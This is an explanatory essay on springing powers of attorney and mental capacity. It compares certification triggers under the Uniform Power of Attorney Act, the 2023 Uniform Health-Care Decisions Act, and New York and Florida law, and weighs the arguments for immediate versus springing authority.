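# Springing powers of attorney and decision-specific capacity: when an agent may stop deferring to a principal

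## Why a power of attorney needs a rule for incapacity

A power of attorney is a written document in which one person, the principal, authorizes another, the agent, to act for her. The agent can pay bills, sign contracts or sell a house, and anything the agent does within that authority binds the principal as if she had done it herself. (English lawyers call the principal the donor and the agent the attorney or donee. The attorney need not be a lawyer, and is commonly a relative or friend.) An owner moving abroad might sign one so that someone at home can complete a sale. Many people now sign one to prepare for old age, so that someone they trust can manage their money if they no longer can.

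A power of attorney works as a way to plan for old age only if the agent's authority outlasts the principal's capacity, meaning her ability, as the law defines it, to make a decision for herself. For most of the history of powers of attorney, the agent's authority ended when the principal lost capacity.

### An authority that ended when people needed it

At common law, the judge-made law that the United States, Canada and Australia inherited from England, an agent's authority ended when the principal died or lost capacity. Boxx (2001), in *The Durable Power of Attorney's Place in the Family of Fiduciary Relationships*, finds two assumptions behind the rule: an agent acts at the principal's direction, and the principal can dismiss the agent at any time. A principal who has lost capacity can neither direct nor dismiss the agent, so the courts treated the agency as ended. Lawyers also argued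 that a person who cannot make a contract herself cannot authorise somebody else to make it for her.

There is some sense in this rule, because an agent whom nobody can instruct or dismiss is a risk to the person he acts for. But it made the power of attorney useless to the people who most wanted it. The Law Reform Commission of British Columbia's *Report on the Enduring Power of Attorney* (1990) describes an elderly client who asks for a power of attorney because he feels his mind weakening. His solicitor had to explain that it would lapse "at the very moment he would wish such a power to become operative".

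The main alternative was guardianship, in which a court appoints somebody to manage the person's affairs. Boxx cites an American estimate that setting one up in 1972 cost $10,000 or more, not counting the cost of running it. Many agents instead kept acting after the principal lost capacity. The English Law Commission, the official body for law reform, thought in 1970 that these agents did useful work, since the court that looked after incapable people's property could not have coped with all the cases. But the agents risked personal liability, and the principal could be liable too. CLIC, a Hong Kong legal information service, cites the 1879 English case *Drew v Nunn* for the rule that a principal who has held somebody out as her agent may stay bound to a third party who did not know of her incapacity. Higgins, in the 1961 article *The Effect of Insanity on Agency Transactions*, blamed that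 decision and a later one for leaving the liability of both principals and agents in considerable doubt.

Somebody also had to decide when the principal had lost capacity. London solicitors quoted by the British Columbia commission recalled that the rule dated from a time when the test was clear-cut, because a man was either certified insane or not. Their own clients declined slowly, and no one could say exactly when they had lost capacity. American courts had similar trouble. According to *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?* (1983), a court's finding of incompetence ended the agency automatically, even if the agent did not know of it, but the standard authorities gave little guidance where no court had ruled.

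The old rule still applies in ordinary agency. WLR Daily's *Blankley v Central Manchester and Manchester Children's University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2014) records an English ruling that a client's incapacity ends her solicitor's authority but does not automatically end the contract between them. In *A principal's mental incapacity and "termination" of the agent's authority*, Leow (2024) still finds the consequences potentially unfair and proposes delaying the termination of authority.

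### The repair, 1954 to 1979

A 1954 Virginia statute created the first durable power of attorney, meaning one that survives the principal's loss of capacity. *The Virginia Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (Hook and Johnson, 2009) explains that the agent's authority continued through the principal's incapacity if the principal had expressly provided for this in the document.

The idea got little attention elsewhere until around 1960, when several national studies found that state laws offered few workable ways to manage an incapable adult's money. In 1963, before anyone had drafted a springing power, the National Council on the Aging reported that old people's difficulty with money was a matter of degree, while the legal remedies were all-or-nothing. "The Not-Quite Incompetent Incompetent" was one of the papers that had prompted the reformers.

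The first national proposal, the Model Special Power of Attorney for Small Property Interests Act of 1964, did nothing about this problem. It came from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model statutes for American states to adopt. Boxx calls the Act timid. The principal had to sign before a judge, who had to approve the document, and the drafters hoped that the judge would know her personally. She also had to state her income and property and file the document with the court clerk. Each state set a cap on the principal's property, and the power lapsed if she exceeded it. The caps ranged from $3,000 to $60,000, though North Dakota had none, and only five states adopted the Act. Its drafters warned that larger estates would require "extensive safeguards" and more complicated procedures.

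Five years later, in the Uniform Probate Code of 1969, the commissioners dropped the judge and the cap and put no such safeguards in their place. The Code, a model code on wills and on the property of people who cannot manage it, opened the durable power to anyone who used the required words. The aim was to provide what the commissioners later called "senility insurance" for people who could not or would not move their assets into a trust. The Code also let a principal write that the power "shall become effective upon the disability of the principal". Craft (2015), in *Preventing Exploitation and Preserving Autonomy*, compares the successive texts and identifies this as the first American provision for a springing power, which takes effect only on a later event, usually the principal's incapacity.

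Springing powers have a clear appeal. The British Columbia commission compared granting one to making a will. An executor has no authority while the testator lives, and nobody takes that as a sign of distrust, because the authority is not needed yet. The comparison is imperfect because people often disagree about whether a principal has lost capacity, but seldom about whether a testator has died.

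Critics of the Code soon asked how anyone could establish "disability" without a court order, when the purpose was to avoid court. The commissioners replied in their comments on the Uniform Durable Power of Attorney Act of 1979, reprinted in the Maine Legislature's *An Act Concerning Authorization to Consent to Powers of Attorney* (1991). They pointed out that a principal could specify how disability would be determined. She could provide that the agent's authority would begin when two or more named people, perhaps her lawyer, doctor or husband, agreed that she could no longer manage her affairs "in a sensible and efficient manner" and gave the agent a signed statement saying so.

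By 1984 every state had some form of durable power, and the Uniform Power of Attorney Act of 2006 has since replaced the 1979 text. The commissioners gave the principal a trigger, the event or finding that gives the agent authority to act, and gave the agent a certificate, the written determination that the trigger has occurred. But they left whoever drafts the document to decide what the people who sign the certificate should look for.

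### Two people with authority over one house

A guardian usually replaces the person he acts for. The Law Commission's *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision Making* (1991) explains that, under English law at the time, once the Court of Protection took charge of a person's property, she became legally incapable of any transaction with it except making a will, even if she was in fact capable. An agent under a power of attorney normally leaves the principal's own powers intact. The British Columbia commission describes the agent as sharing the principal's ability to exercise her rights, and holding it alone only once she can no longer exercise them.

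The date of the trigger matters even though the principal keeps her own legal power after it. From that date, she and the agent can both spend from the same account and sell the same house. If they disagree, a bank or buyer holding a certificate has some reason to listen to the agent. The principal may still have the right to decide but find that nobody will act on her decision.

### Three ways to define incapacity

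A widow with early dementia might be able to choose her daughter as her agent and run her weekly budget, but not to weigh an offer for her house. She might also be clearer in the morning than later in the day. If she signs a springing power of attorney naming her daughter, it will take effect when she loses capacity, but these facts don't settle whether she already has.

A test based on diagnosis would treat a principal with dementia as lacking capacity solely because dementia is a disorder of the mind. English law long worked this way for some purposes. Before 1959, the court took over the management of certain detained patients' property without enquiring into what they could do. The Law Commission's example of the jury rules shows how such a test goes wrong in both directions. The rules excluded people who regularly saw a doctor for mental illness, however able they were, but did not mention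 severely handicapped people who lived at home without treatment. Courts now resist inferring incapacity from illness. Lum (2025), in *Judge revokes 86-year-old woman's lasting power of attorney granted to older brother*, reports a first-instance decision in Singapore in which the judge revoked the power but noted that a neurodegenerative disease does not necessarily mean a lack of mental capacity.

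A test of outcome judges capacity by how wise the choice is. Under this test, the widow lacks capacity if she accepts half of what the house is worth and has it if she holds out for the full price. But she might have understood neither offer, and many intelligent people sell houses badly. The common law rejects the test in principle, because capacity depends on understanding, and a person who understands what she is deciding is free to make a foolish decision. In practice, assessors still tend to apply it. The Law Commission cited American and Australian research suggesting that doctors are readier to find a patient competent when she agrees to the treatment they propose. The 1979 commissioners' phrase about managing affairs sensibly also encourages assessors to judge the choice itself.

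A functional test assesses what a person can do with the information needed for a decision. In the basic common-law version, she must understand in broad terms, at the relevant time, what she is doing and its likely effects. English courts require little understanding when the sum is trivial and a great deal when she is disposing of her only valuable asset, such as her house. The relevant time can be short. A voter whose incapacity lifts temporarily can vote during that interval, and the polling station official judges her capacity at that moment.

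On this test the widow has capacity for her budget and for the choice of her daughter, but not for the sale. Lawyers call this partial capacity. If she can follow her bank statement at ten in the morning but not at six in the evening, she also has fluctuating capacity, which means she has capacity for a given decision only at some times. The functional test is the most accurate of the three, and the Law Commission later recommended it. It is also the only one under which the question "has she lost capacity?" can't be answered without specifying a decision and a time.

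### Two errors and who pays for them

A trigger can fail by passing authority to the agent while the principal still has capacity (a false trigger) or by not passing it after she has lost capacity (a missed trigger). In the Singapore High Court judgment *XKG v XKF*, Teh (2025) wrote that the country's scheme for durable powers centers on balancing protecting people who lack capacity with preserving the autonomy of those who retain it.

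A false trigger harms the principal, at best by letting somebody else make decisions that she could have made, and at worst by giving a dishonest agent control of her property earlier than necessary. Craft gathers several American surveys on the abuse of powers of attorney. In one from 1993, 66 percent of 410 lawyers, judges, prosecutors and service providers had come across such abuse, and in nearly half of the cases they described, they estimated that the agent had exploited three quarters or more of the victim's assets. The 66 percent is the share of professionals who had seen abuse, not the share of powers that are abused, so the surveys are better evidence of how much a principal can lose than of how often abuse happens. Boxx reports a general view that abuse is unusual given how many powers are in use. Most such abuse also doesn't require a false trigger, since a dishonest agent can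 steal from a principal who really has lost capacity.

Legislators have sometimes accepted that a springing power may take effect by mistake, so that third parties can be certain whether it is in force. Banks were reluctant to deal with an agent whose authority depended on a fact they could not check. In 1988 New York therefore provided that a springing power takes effect when the person the principal has named declares so in writing, even if the declaration is wrong. This protects the bank but leaves the principal to bear the consequences of a mistake.

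A missed trigger harms more people. Bills go unpaid, the daughter can do nothing about them, and the family may have to ask a court for the guardianship that the document was meant to avoid. The principal can also harm herself. In English law, a contract binds a person who lacked the capacity to make it unless she can prove that the other side knew she lacked it. If the widow signs a bad contract for her house one evening, and the buyer reasonably believes she has capacity, she may have to honour it. A principal who has lost capacity may also not notice that anything is wrong, whereas one who still has it can at least protest or revoke the power.

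A better doctor would reduce both errors but could not remove them from the widow's case, because the doctor has to give a single yes-or-no answer about a woman whose capacity varies with the decision and the hour. Certifying incapacity would be a false trigger for the weekly budget, and declining to certify it would be a missed trigger for the house. The doctor might also reach a different answer at ten in the morning than at six.

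## Authority that begins with a written certificate of incapacity

A springing power of attorney lets a principal agree to help she expects to need later without accepting any now. The widow wants her daughter to take over her finances if she becomes unable to run them, which may never happen, since many people keep their capacity until they die. If she signs a power that takes effect at once, her daughter can use it at the bank the next morning, and the widow may learn of it only from her statement. Under a springing power, her daughter has to wait until somebody states in writing that the widow can no longer manage her finances.

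The best argument for springing powers is that someone other than the agent must certify the incapacity. An immediate power depends entirely on the agent's restraint. Under a springing power, a dishonest daughter should first have to deceive or recruit whoever signs the certificate. The certificate also gives an honest daughter a dated document to show her brothers if they later accuse her of taking over too soon. A widow who would never hand over control today might well sign if control passes only on a condition she hopes will never occur. If she signs nothing, her family may end up asking a court for a guardian.

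A principal keeps her own legal power under either kind of document, so delaying the agent's authority preserves only her position as the one person who can act. That may matter a great deal to somebody who has run her own affairs for sixty years, but it is hard to know how many principals feel this way. The drafters' official comment on the modern American rule, printed in the Colorado Code's *When Power of Attorney Effective* (2021), cites a 2002 survey of lawyers by Linda Whitton. Of those who responded, 23 percent reported that their clients preferred springing powers, 61 percent reported a preference for immediate ones, and 16 percent saw no trend. These figures reflect lawyers' impressions and do not show what share of clients preferred each kind. Yet 89 percent of the lawyers thought that the law should allow springing powers. If the same lawyers answered both questions, at least half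 of them supported allowing springing powers even though they reported that their own clients preferred immediate ones.

### Section 109, step by step

Section 109 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, the 2006 model statute on powers over property, makes a power of attorney effective when the principal signs it, unless the document provides otherwise. The drafters reasoned that an agent fit to hold a springing power is also fit to hold an immediate one. So if the widow signs a form without specifying when it takes effect, her daughter has authority that day.

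To make the power springing, the widow must name a future date or event in the document. She may also authorize one or more people to determine in writing that the event has occurred. Section 109 does not require these people to have any qualifications or to examine her, so she could choose her doctor, her sister or her accountant.

If the power takes effect on the principal's incapacity and she has named nobody to determine it, or the person she named is unable or unwilling to decide, the section lets a physician or licensed psychologist determine that she has an impairment that makes her incapacitated. If she is missing, detained or unable to return to the United States, a lawyer, a judge or an appropriate government official makes the determination. The drafters had in mind officials such as State Department officers, military officers and police.

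According to the comment, nobody can use the fallback to challenge a determination by the person the principal chose. The text also seems to rule out the fallback when that person finds that the principal still has capacity. Suppose the widow names her family doctor, who examines her and concludes that she can still manage. He was able and willing to decide, so on the natural reading her daughter cannot seek a different finding from a psychologist. That suits a principal who wants her power of attorney to be hard to activate, but if the doctor is wrong, the daughter probably has to go to court.

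American privacy law (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, or HIPAA) restricts what a doctor may tell other people about a patient. Without an exception, the daughter might need authority to get the medical evidence that would give her authority. Section 109 therefore lets the person whom the principal authorized to determine incapacity act as her "personal representative" under HIPAA. That person can see the principal's records and talk to her doctor, but section 109 gives them no say over her treatment. It covers only someone the principal authorized in the document. If a widow relies on the fallback, doctors may certify her incapacity, but section 109 gives nobody in her family access to her records.

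Washington tightened the fallback when it adopted the Act. Under the Revised Code of Washington's *Power of attorney* (2016), the physician or psychologist must have personally examined the principal and must not be related to her or to the agent by blood or marriage. Washington also removed lawyers from the list of people who may certify that a principal is missing or detained. These limits apply only to the fallback, so a principal can still name anyone she likes, and that person need not examine her.

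### An inability to manage property

The certificate has to match the Act's definition of incapacity. The principal must be unable to manage her property or business affairs for a reason the Act recognizes. She may have an impairment in her ability to take in and evaluate information, or to make or communicate decisions, even with technological assistance. Or she may be missing, detained, or outside the United States and unable to return.

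Some of this resembles the functional test. A diagnosis of dementia is not enough by itself, because the principal must also be unable to manage. A foolish investment is not enough either, because an impairment must be the cause. The second group of causes is unrelated to the principal's mind. A principal in a foreign prison may fully understand her finances and still count as incapacitated because she cannot access them.

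Unlike the functional test, the definition concerns managing property in general, not a particular transaction, so a careful doctor could defend either answer on whether the widow is incapacitated. Under Section 109, he cannot certify her incapacity for the house sale alone. If he signs, her daughter gains every power in the document.

This is a feature of the standard trigger, but the widow can write a different one because section 109 allows a power to begin on any future event or contingency. Her document could let her daughter sell the house once a named doctor certifies that the widow cannot understand the terms of a sale, and require a separate certificate before the daughter has authority over the widow's current account. This document would fit her condition much better, but it would be longer, and every bank clerk and land registrar who handled it would have to work out which certificate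 applied.

### What a bank may rely on

A certificate of incapacity is of little use to the daughter until a bank acts on it. Under the Act, a bank that receives a notarized power of attorney may ask the agent to certify, under penalty of perjury, any fact about the principal, the agent or the document, and may then rely on that certification without investigating further. The Act's optional certification form includes a statement that, if the power was to begin on some event, the event has occurred.

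Relying on the daughter's sworn statement that her authority has begun is convenient for the bank, which never has to judge the widow's mental capacity. But it weakens the protection that made the springing power attractive to the widow, because the person who gains the authority also swears that it has begun. A cautious bank will want to see the doctor's certificate as well, but a bank that accepts the daughter's word in good faith may be protected even if no doctor signed one. The threat of a perjury charge gives the daughter a reason to be truthful, and a false certification would be good evidence against her later. Neither safeguard helps much if the only person likely to check is her mother, who may no longer be able to.

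### A fuller procedure for medical decisions

Authority over medical treatment usually starts with incapacity too, since a patient who can decide for herself does so. In this field the commissioners have gone much further than section 109. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023) replaced a model statute of 1993, and sections 4 to 6 set out how a finding of incapacity comes about and how a patient can fight it. (The Commission is the same body that drafted the earlier power of attorney acts.)

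Suppose the widow is in the hospital and her doctors propose an operation. Section 4 presumes that she has capacity. To rebut the presumption, a physician or psychologist must find that she lacks capacity after a contemporaneous examination, which means examining her in her present condition rather than relying on an old report or a colleague's. The examination may take place by video call where state law allows it. States may also let physician assistants, advanced practice nurses and social workers who have training in such findings make them. In an emergency, if none of these people is reasonably available, the professional in charge of her care may make the finding.

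Under the 2023 Act, whoever finds a patient incapable must reach a reasonable degree of certainty and sign a record with an opinion on the cause, nature, extent and probable duration of the incapacity. Extent matters because a patient may be able to make one treatment decision and not another, and duration matters because a finding can lapse when the patient recovers. Section 109 has no such requirements, so a certificate under it may be a single signed sentence.

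Under section 5, the widow and her surrogate (the Act's word for an agent, a guardian or a relative who decides by default) must hear of the finding as soon as is reasonably feasible. She may then object by telling the professional responsible for her care, by putting it in writing, or by any other act that makes her objection clear. Once she objects, everyone must treat her as having capacity unless

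- she withdraws the objection,
- a court finds that she lacks capacity,
- she needs a prompt decision to avoid imminent death or serious harm, or
- a second qualified professional confirms the finding.

The 1993 statute was silent on what should happen when a patient disagreed.

The second professional may not be a relative or live-in partner of the first, but the text allows a colleague on the same ward who has just read the first one's notes. The confirmation may therefore be less independent than it looks. A second finding cannot justify withholding or withdrawing life-sustaining treatment from a patient who is asking for it.

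Section 6 lets the patient, her professionals, the hospital, and people with an interest in her welfare petition a court. The court must appoint a lawyer for her if she has none, or a guardian ad litem (someone who represents her best interests in the case), depending on which the state chooses. The suggested deadlines in the model text are seven days from the petition for the hearing and seven days from the hearing for the decision. The court may find incapacity only on clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the balance of probabilities used in most civil cases.

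Few states have adopted any of this, though at least three had enacted the 2023 Act by late 2026. Delaware's governor signed it on September 30, 2024, according to BillSponsor's *Delaware Senate Bill 309* (2024), and it took effect a year later. Utah's version, in the Utah Code's *Presumption of capacity* (2025), has been in force since January 1, 2026, and omits social workers from the list of examiners. Oklahoma's governor approved a third version in May 2026, but the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Ceremonial Signing Recognizes New Protections for Healthcare Decision-Making* (2026) gives its effective date as July 1, 2027. Oklahoma courts will have to appoint both a lawyer for an unrepresented patient and a guardian ad litem, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Oklahoma legislature creates right to counsel for capacity determinations* (2026).

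Other states held back. Colorado's uniform law commission took the Act off its agenda in December 2025, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2025). A Hawaii bill, listed as failed in Civil Beat's *SB 3077* (2026), would have kept the examination, the notice and the court review but dropped the patient's right to object and the second finding. A patient who disagreed with her doctor would have had to go to court.

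### New York lets the objection win

New York puts the burden of going to court on the other side. FindLaw's text of the state's Public Health Law, current to January 2026, begins much as the 2023 Act does. The practitioner in charge of the patient's care determines in writing that she lacks capacity and gives an opinion on the incapacity's cause, nature, extent and probable duration. Another practitioner must confirm the finding before anyone withdraws life-sustaining treatment, and a psychiatrist must be involved if a hospital patient's incapacity comes from mental illness. The patient gets oral and written notice if there is any sign that she can understand it.

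If a patient objects to a finding of incapacity, her objection prevails unless a court determines that she lacks capacity. A second doctor's agreement does not override her objection. The same rule applies to her agent's decisions, so a patient who accepts that her daughter is in charge can still block an operation her daughter has approved.

The two rules lead to different mistakes. A patient who really has lost capacity may refuse treatment because she believes the nurses are poisoning her. Under the 2023 Act, a second examiner could confirm her incapacity that afternoon. In New York, the hospital has to go to court, and meanwhile she may go without treatment that she would have wanted. Another patient may have capacity but be angry and hard of hearing, and two busy doctors may wrongly conclude that she lacks it. In New York, she keeps the right to decide until a court has heard the case.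 Under the 2023 Act, she loses that right unless somebody petitions for her, and an answer can take up to fourteen days even in a state that adopts the suggested time limits.

Which rule is better depends on how common each kind of patient is and how long treatment can wait. New York's rule seems better to me when a decision can wait two weeks, because the delay does little harm and a mistaken finding of incapacity takes away the patient's choice. If the decision must be made this week, the 2023 Act's rule is better.

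Neither finding affects the widow's control of her bank account. New York's statute expressly provides that a determination about health care is not a finding of incapacity for any other purpose, and the comment to the 2023 Act contains a similar statement. Her daughter could therefore have authority to consent to surgery but not to pay the hospital's bill.

### Who may sign

The official comment to section 109 allows the principal to authorize "the agent or someone else" to verify that the trigger has occurred. The widow can therefore make her daughter both agent and certifier. The springing power then differs very little from an immediate one, because no second person has to agree that the widow is incapacitated. The daughter only has to write and sign a statement saying so, which may be used against her later if it is false.

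Under the 2023 Act, the surrogate may not make the finding of incapacity, and neither may a member of the surrogate's family, a member of the patient's family, or the patient's live-in partner or that partner's descendants. The ban applies even to relatives who are physicians. New York's ban is narrower, because it prevents a practitioner whom the patient has appointed as agent from determining the patient's incapacity but does not mention the agent's relatives. The agent can ask the attending practitioner for a determination, which seems the right role for her because she is often the first to notice that something has changed.

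The law is stricter about who certifies incapacity for an operation than for the sale of a house, even though theft is the more familiar worry about agents. Part of the reason is probably practical. A patient facing an operation is already surrounded by people qualified to examine her, so barring her family from certifying causes almost no difficulty. A widow who has stopped opening her mail is at home, and her daughter may be the only person who knows. Requiring an outsider to certify her incapacity means finding one, paying him, and getting the widow to see him.

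There is also a good reason to name the agent as certifier: a daughter who visits every day sees her mother on good days and bad, which a doctor can't do in a twenty-minute appointment. But the person who certifies incapacity can know the principal well without being the one who gains authority. The widow could name a sister or an old friend who knows her equally well and has no interest in the money. If she trusts only her daughter, she may as well sign an immediate power, which doesn't require a certificate.

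### Craft's case for changing the default

Most of these arrangements are available only to a principal who knows to ask for them. The statutory form that accompanies the Uniform Power of Attorney Act follows the Act's default of immediate authority, so anyone who wants a springing power has to write it in under "special instructions". Craft, a law professor who directs an elder law clinic in Alabama, thinks springing authority should be the default instead. He accepts that immediate authority may be better for a particular client with a lawyer, but he is concerned about the default because it governs people who fill in the form without advice.

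Craft's main argument is autonomy. People sign durable powers for a need that may never arise. A springing power leaves the principal in sole control unless she comes to need help, while an immediate power gives the agent authority over her home, investments and bank accounts during years when she can manage them herself. Craft adds that springing authority may prevent exploitation, because it delays the agent's first opportunity and involves a third party. He also expects people to be more willing to sign springing powers, so that fewer will need guardians later.

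I find the autonomy argument the strongest of these. A default should give people who have not thought about a question the result they would most likely have chosen, and someone who signs a form "in case anything happens to me" probably does not mean to share her bank account immediately. Whitton's survey points the other way, but her lawyers were describing clients who had a lawyer to explain the options, so it is weak evidence about Craft's unadvised signers.

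The protection against exploitation is less reliable. It depends on a third party who actually checks the principal's capacity, and a bank that accepts the agent's own certification may never hear from one. A springing default would also impose a trigger on people who signed without advice and had not planned for it. They would have named no certifier and signed no release for their records, and their families would discover this only when the agent needed to act. As a result, some of the guardianships that Craft hopes to avoid would still happen.

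His other proposal avoids both problems. He wants the form to present the principal with the choice between immediate and springing authority, so that she makes it knowingly. Such a form could also include a space beside that choice for her to name the person who will certify her incapacity.

### When the trigger fails

A springing power can be valid and still never be used, usually because a doctor won't sign the certificate, the principal refuses to see a doctor, or a bank won't accept the certificate. A drafter can address each problem, but most of the remedies give up some of the protection the trigger was meant to provide.

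A doctor may refuse to sign the certificate because it has legal consequences, because the family may be quarreling, or because he knows how to test memory but may not know how to judge whether a patient can "manage property". The named doctor may also have retired or died. If he is unwilling or unavailable, Section 109 allows another physician or psychologist to certify incapacity, but the family still has to find one, who may have the same misgivings. A better document identifies the certifier by role ("my primary care physician at the time") and names alternates, at least one of whom is not a doctor. It defines the trigger by things an observer can check, such as whether the principal can explain what her regular bills are for, and includes a blank certificate with that test printed on it. A separate privacy release, effective on signing, allows the doctor to talk to the family before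 the agent has authority.

Requiring two doctors to certify incapacity, rather than accepting either one's signature, makes the power less likely to start too soon but more likely to fail to start when it is needed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor certifies 80 percent of principals who have lost capacity and wrongly certifies 10 percent of those who still have it. If two doctors must agree, and they judge independently, the power starts for 64 percent of the principals who need it (0.8 × 0.8) and 1 percent of those who don't (0.1 × 0.1). If either signature is enough, the figures are 96 percent and 19 percent. Real doctors read the same records and make some of the same mistakes, so the actual difference is smaller, but the tradeoff remains. A principal who fears a grasping relative has reason to require both signatures, and one who fears unpaid bills has reason to accept either.

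Certifying incapacity is harder when the principal refuses to be examined. She may refuse because illness has made her suspicious, or simply because the request insults her. A power of attorney does not give anyone the authority to force an examination. The uniform version of section 109 does not require one, so a willing physician could rely on records and on what people around her have seen. Washington's fallback rule does require one, but a principal there can name a certifier in the document and authorize that person to certify without an examination if she declines it.

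Some drafters might make refusal the trigger, so that the agent's authority begins if the principal refuses an examination for, say, thirty days. Section 109 seems to permit this, since a refusal is a future event, but it's a bad idea for most people. A capable woman who refused a doctor's appointment because she was tired of her daughter's hints would lose sole control of her money. She could revoke the power only if people still believed she had the capacity to do so. A clause that lets the certifier consider a refusal along with other evidence is safer.

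A bank's staff may also doubt that the certificate matches the document, or object that it is eight months old. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a bank has seven business days to accept a notarized power or request the agent's certification or a lawyer's opinion, and five more once it receives what it requested. If it refuses without a good reason, a court can order it to accept the power and pay the agent's legal fees. Depending on which version a state enacted, the duty covers all notarized powers or only those on the official form. But a bank may still refuse if it believes in good faith that the agent lacks authority. It has more grounds for that belief with a springing power than with an immediate one, because the agent's authority depends on a fact outside the document.

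The power of attorney should leave the bank as little as possible to interpret. The principal should have it notarized and use the official form where the state has one. She can add a clause under which anyone who receives a certificate in the attached form may treat it as conclusive, although this clause, like New York's 1988 rule for springing powers, lets the bank rely on a certificate that is wrong. She should also take the document to the bank while she is well, so that any objection comes up when she can still sign a new one.

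## Immediate authority and confirmation by a court or public body

The widow's daughter may be unable to get a private certificate, or to make a bank accept it, while bills go unpaid. A careless certifier may also sign one while the widow can still manage her affairs, and no official will review it. Many American lawyers therefore prefer to drop the trigger and give the agent authority as soon as the power of attorney is signed. Quebec, Switzerland, Japan and Ireland keep a trigger but require a court or public body to confirm it before the agent may act.

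### Trusting the agent from the day of signing

Linda Whitton, a law professor, was the reporter (in effect the chief drafter) for the Uniform Power of Attorney Act. In *Durable Powers as an Alternative to Guardianship* (2007), she finds a "fundamental irony" in springing powers. A widow who signs one trusts her daughter with everything at the time when she will be least able to check on her, but withholds that authority now, while she can still read her statements and revoke the power. If she withholds it because she doesn't trust her daughter that far, Whitton thinks she should choose somebody else. The drafters made immediate authority the default on the same reasoning, which the official comment in the Colorado Code calls a "best practices" philosophy.

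This is a good argument against using a trigger to make up for a bad choice of agent. It is weaker support for the claim that anyone fit to hold a springing power is also fit to hold an immediate one. Once the widow can't manage her finances, the alternative to her daughter is unpaid bills or a guardian, so some risk of theft is worth accepting. While she can still manage, her daughter's authority benefits her much less, and the same risk may not be worth it. She can therefore consistently trust her daughter to act in an emergency and deny her access to the account until then.

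Immediate authority also lasts longer. Suppose, with invented figures, that any agent has a 1 percent chance each year of starting to steal, and that the widow signs at 65, loses capacity at 83 and dies at 87. An immediate power exposes her to theft for 22 years and a springing one for 4, so the chance of theft is about 20 percent instead of 4 percent. But for the first 18 years she can notice a theft and dismiss the agent, who then can't steal from her after she loses capacity. Which power is safer therefore depends on how much theft she would catch while she still has capacity.

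Whitton's most practical point is that if both women have authority while the widow is well, she can see whether her daughter keeps records, follows instructions and pays on time, and can pick another agent if not. Under a springing power, the daughter starts only after her mother has lost the ability to judge her work. A trial period should expose carelessness fairly well, but it is much less likely to expose a patient thief, who has every reason to behave well until nobody is checking.

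Craft, who wants springing authority to be the default, answers that honest agents are hard to find. He cites Whitton herself, who doubts that principals can find a separate person to monitor the agent, since most struggle to identify even one trustworthy person. Advice to choose a more trustworthy agent doesn't help the widow if her daughter is the only candidate.

Immediate authority also suits people who need help but are not fully incapacitated. The widow might break a hip, or be abroad when a sale closes. If her mind fails slowly, her daughter can take over one task at a time, and nobody has to declare her mother incapable. Whitton draws on Marshall Kapp, another legal scholar, who describes older people as often neither independent nor fully incapable. Kapp expects that sharing decisions early will teach the family what the older person wants. For a principal with partial capacity,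 this gradual approach is better than a certificate that activates every power in the document at once. However, the law does not confine the daughter to the tasks her mother needs help with. Her authority is complete from the first day, and only her own restraint and her mother's attention limit how she uses it.

Whitton also worries that a principal who signs a springing power will put off telling her agent what she wants. Craft thinks the opposite is more likely, because a principal who fears an immediate power may hide it. Some clients sign an immediate power and leave it with their lawyer, who hands it to the agent after deciding that the client has lost capacity. This arrangement still depends on a finding of incapacity, but the lawyer makes it and follows fewer rules. If the agent gets hold of the document early, her authority is already valid.

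### What the 2002 survey asked

Both sides cite the same survey about what principals prefer. Whitton (2003) reports in *Crossing State Lines with Durable Powers* that the uniform law commissioners' board on trusts and estates sent the survey to the elder law and probate sections of every state bar and to the leaders of the American Bar Association's property and probate section. The board also sent it to two national bodies of specialists, one for trust and estate lawyers and the other for elder law lawyers. The 371 respondents came from all but seven American jurisdictions.

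Of these specialist lawyers, 61 percent thought clients preferred immediate powers and 23 percent thought they preferred springing ones, yet 89 percent wanted springing powers to be allowed. Seventy-four percent thought a statute should require a confirming affidavit before a springing power takes effect.

The survey is a fair guide to what specialist lawyers thought in 2002, but it did not include principals. Clients usually hear about the choice from their lawyers, and most will choose immediate powers if their lawyer recommends them. Craft calls for a survey of the general public on when people assume an agent's authority begins and which kind of power they prefer.

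### Florida stops recognising new springing powers

Florida has gone further than the uniform act by no longer letting people create springing powers. The Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2011) records a vote of 115 to 0 for a new power of attorney law, which took effect on October 1, 2011. A power signed since then is ineffective if it provides that it will begin at a future date or on a future event. The rule remains in the Florida Statutes' *When power of attorney is effective* (2025). If a widow in Florida writes "only if I become incapacitated" into her document, the power will never take effect, and her family may find this out only when they need it.

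Springing powers signed before that date remain valid, but they now follow a single procedure, set out in the Florida House of Representatives' *When power of attorney is effective*. The agent must deliver an affidavit from the physician with primary responsibility for the principal's care. The physician must swear that they are licensed in Florida, that they are the primary physician, and that they believe the principal lacks the capacity to manage property. A bank can check those statements quickly. But a specialist who knows the principal's memory better can't sign in the primary physician's place, and the section provides no alternative if the primary physician refuses.

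The other exception lets members of the armed forces sign a power in advance that takes effect on deployment, according to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2011). A deployment order is easy to prove and doesn't come in degrees, so the exception avoids most of the problems with using incapacity as a trigger.

Florida accepts a power of attorney that was validly signed under another state's rules, but Florida law governs the effect of any power used there. On a natural reading, a springing power signed in Georgia in 2015 would be validly signed but have no effect in Florida. Anyone retiring to Florida with such a document should sign a new one while they still have the capacity to do so.

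Florida pairs immediate authority with safeguards. The 2011 law requires two witnesses and a notary. It gives no effect to a general clause letting the agent do everything the principal could do, and it requires the principal to sign or initial separately for certain powers. If somebody asks a court to find the principal incapacitated, the agent's authority stops until the court decides or allows it to continue. A bank may also refuse an agent whom it has reported to the adult protection office for suspected abuse. These rules limit what an agent can do and let others interrupt her, which may protect a principal better than delaying the agent's authority. They don't help a principal who wants to run her own affairs alone for as long as she can.

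### How often agents steal

The choice between the two forms should depend on how often agents abuse each of them, but nobody knows how often they do. Whitton noted in 2007 that no national system tracked financial exploitation of older people, let alone exploitation through powers of attorney. General figures have improved since. In the year to June 2023, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit counted about 155,000 reports of suspected exploitation from banks and other firms, covering roughly $27 billion in transactions. But these reports include many scams by strangers and don't separate immediate from springing powers.

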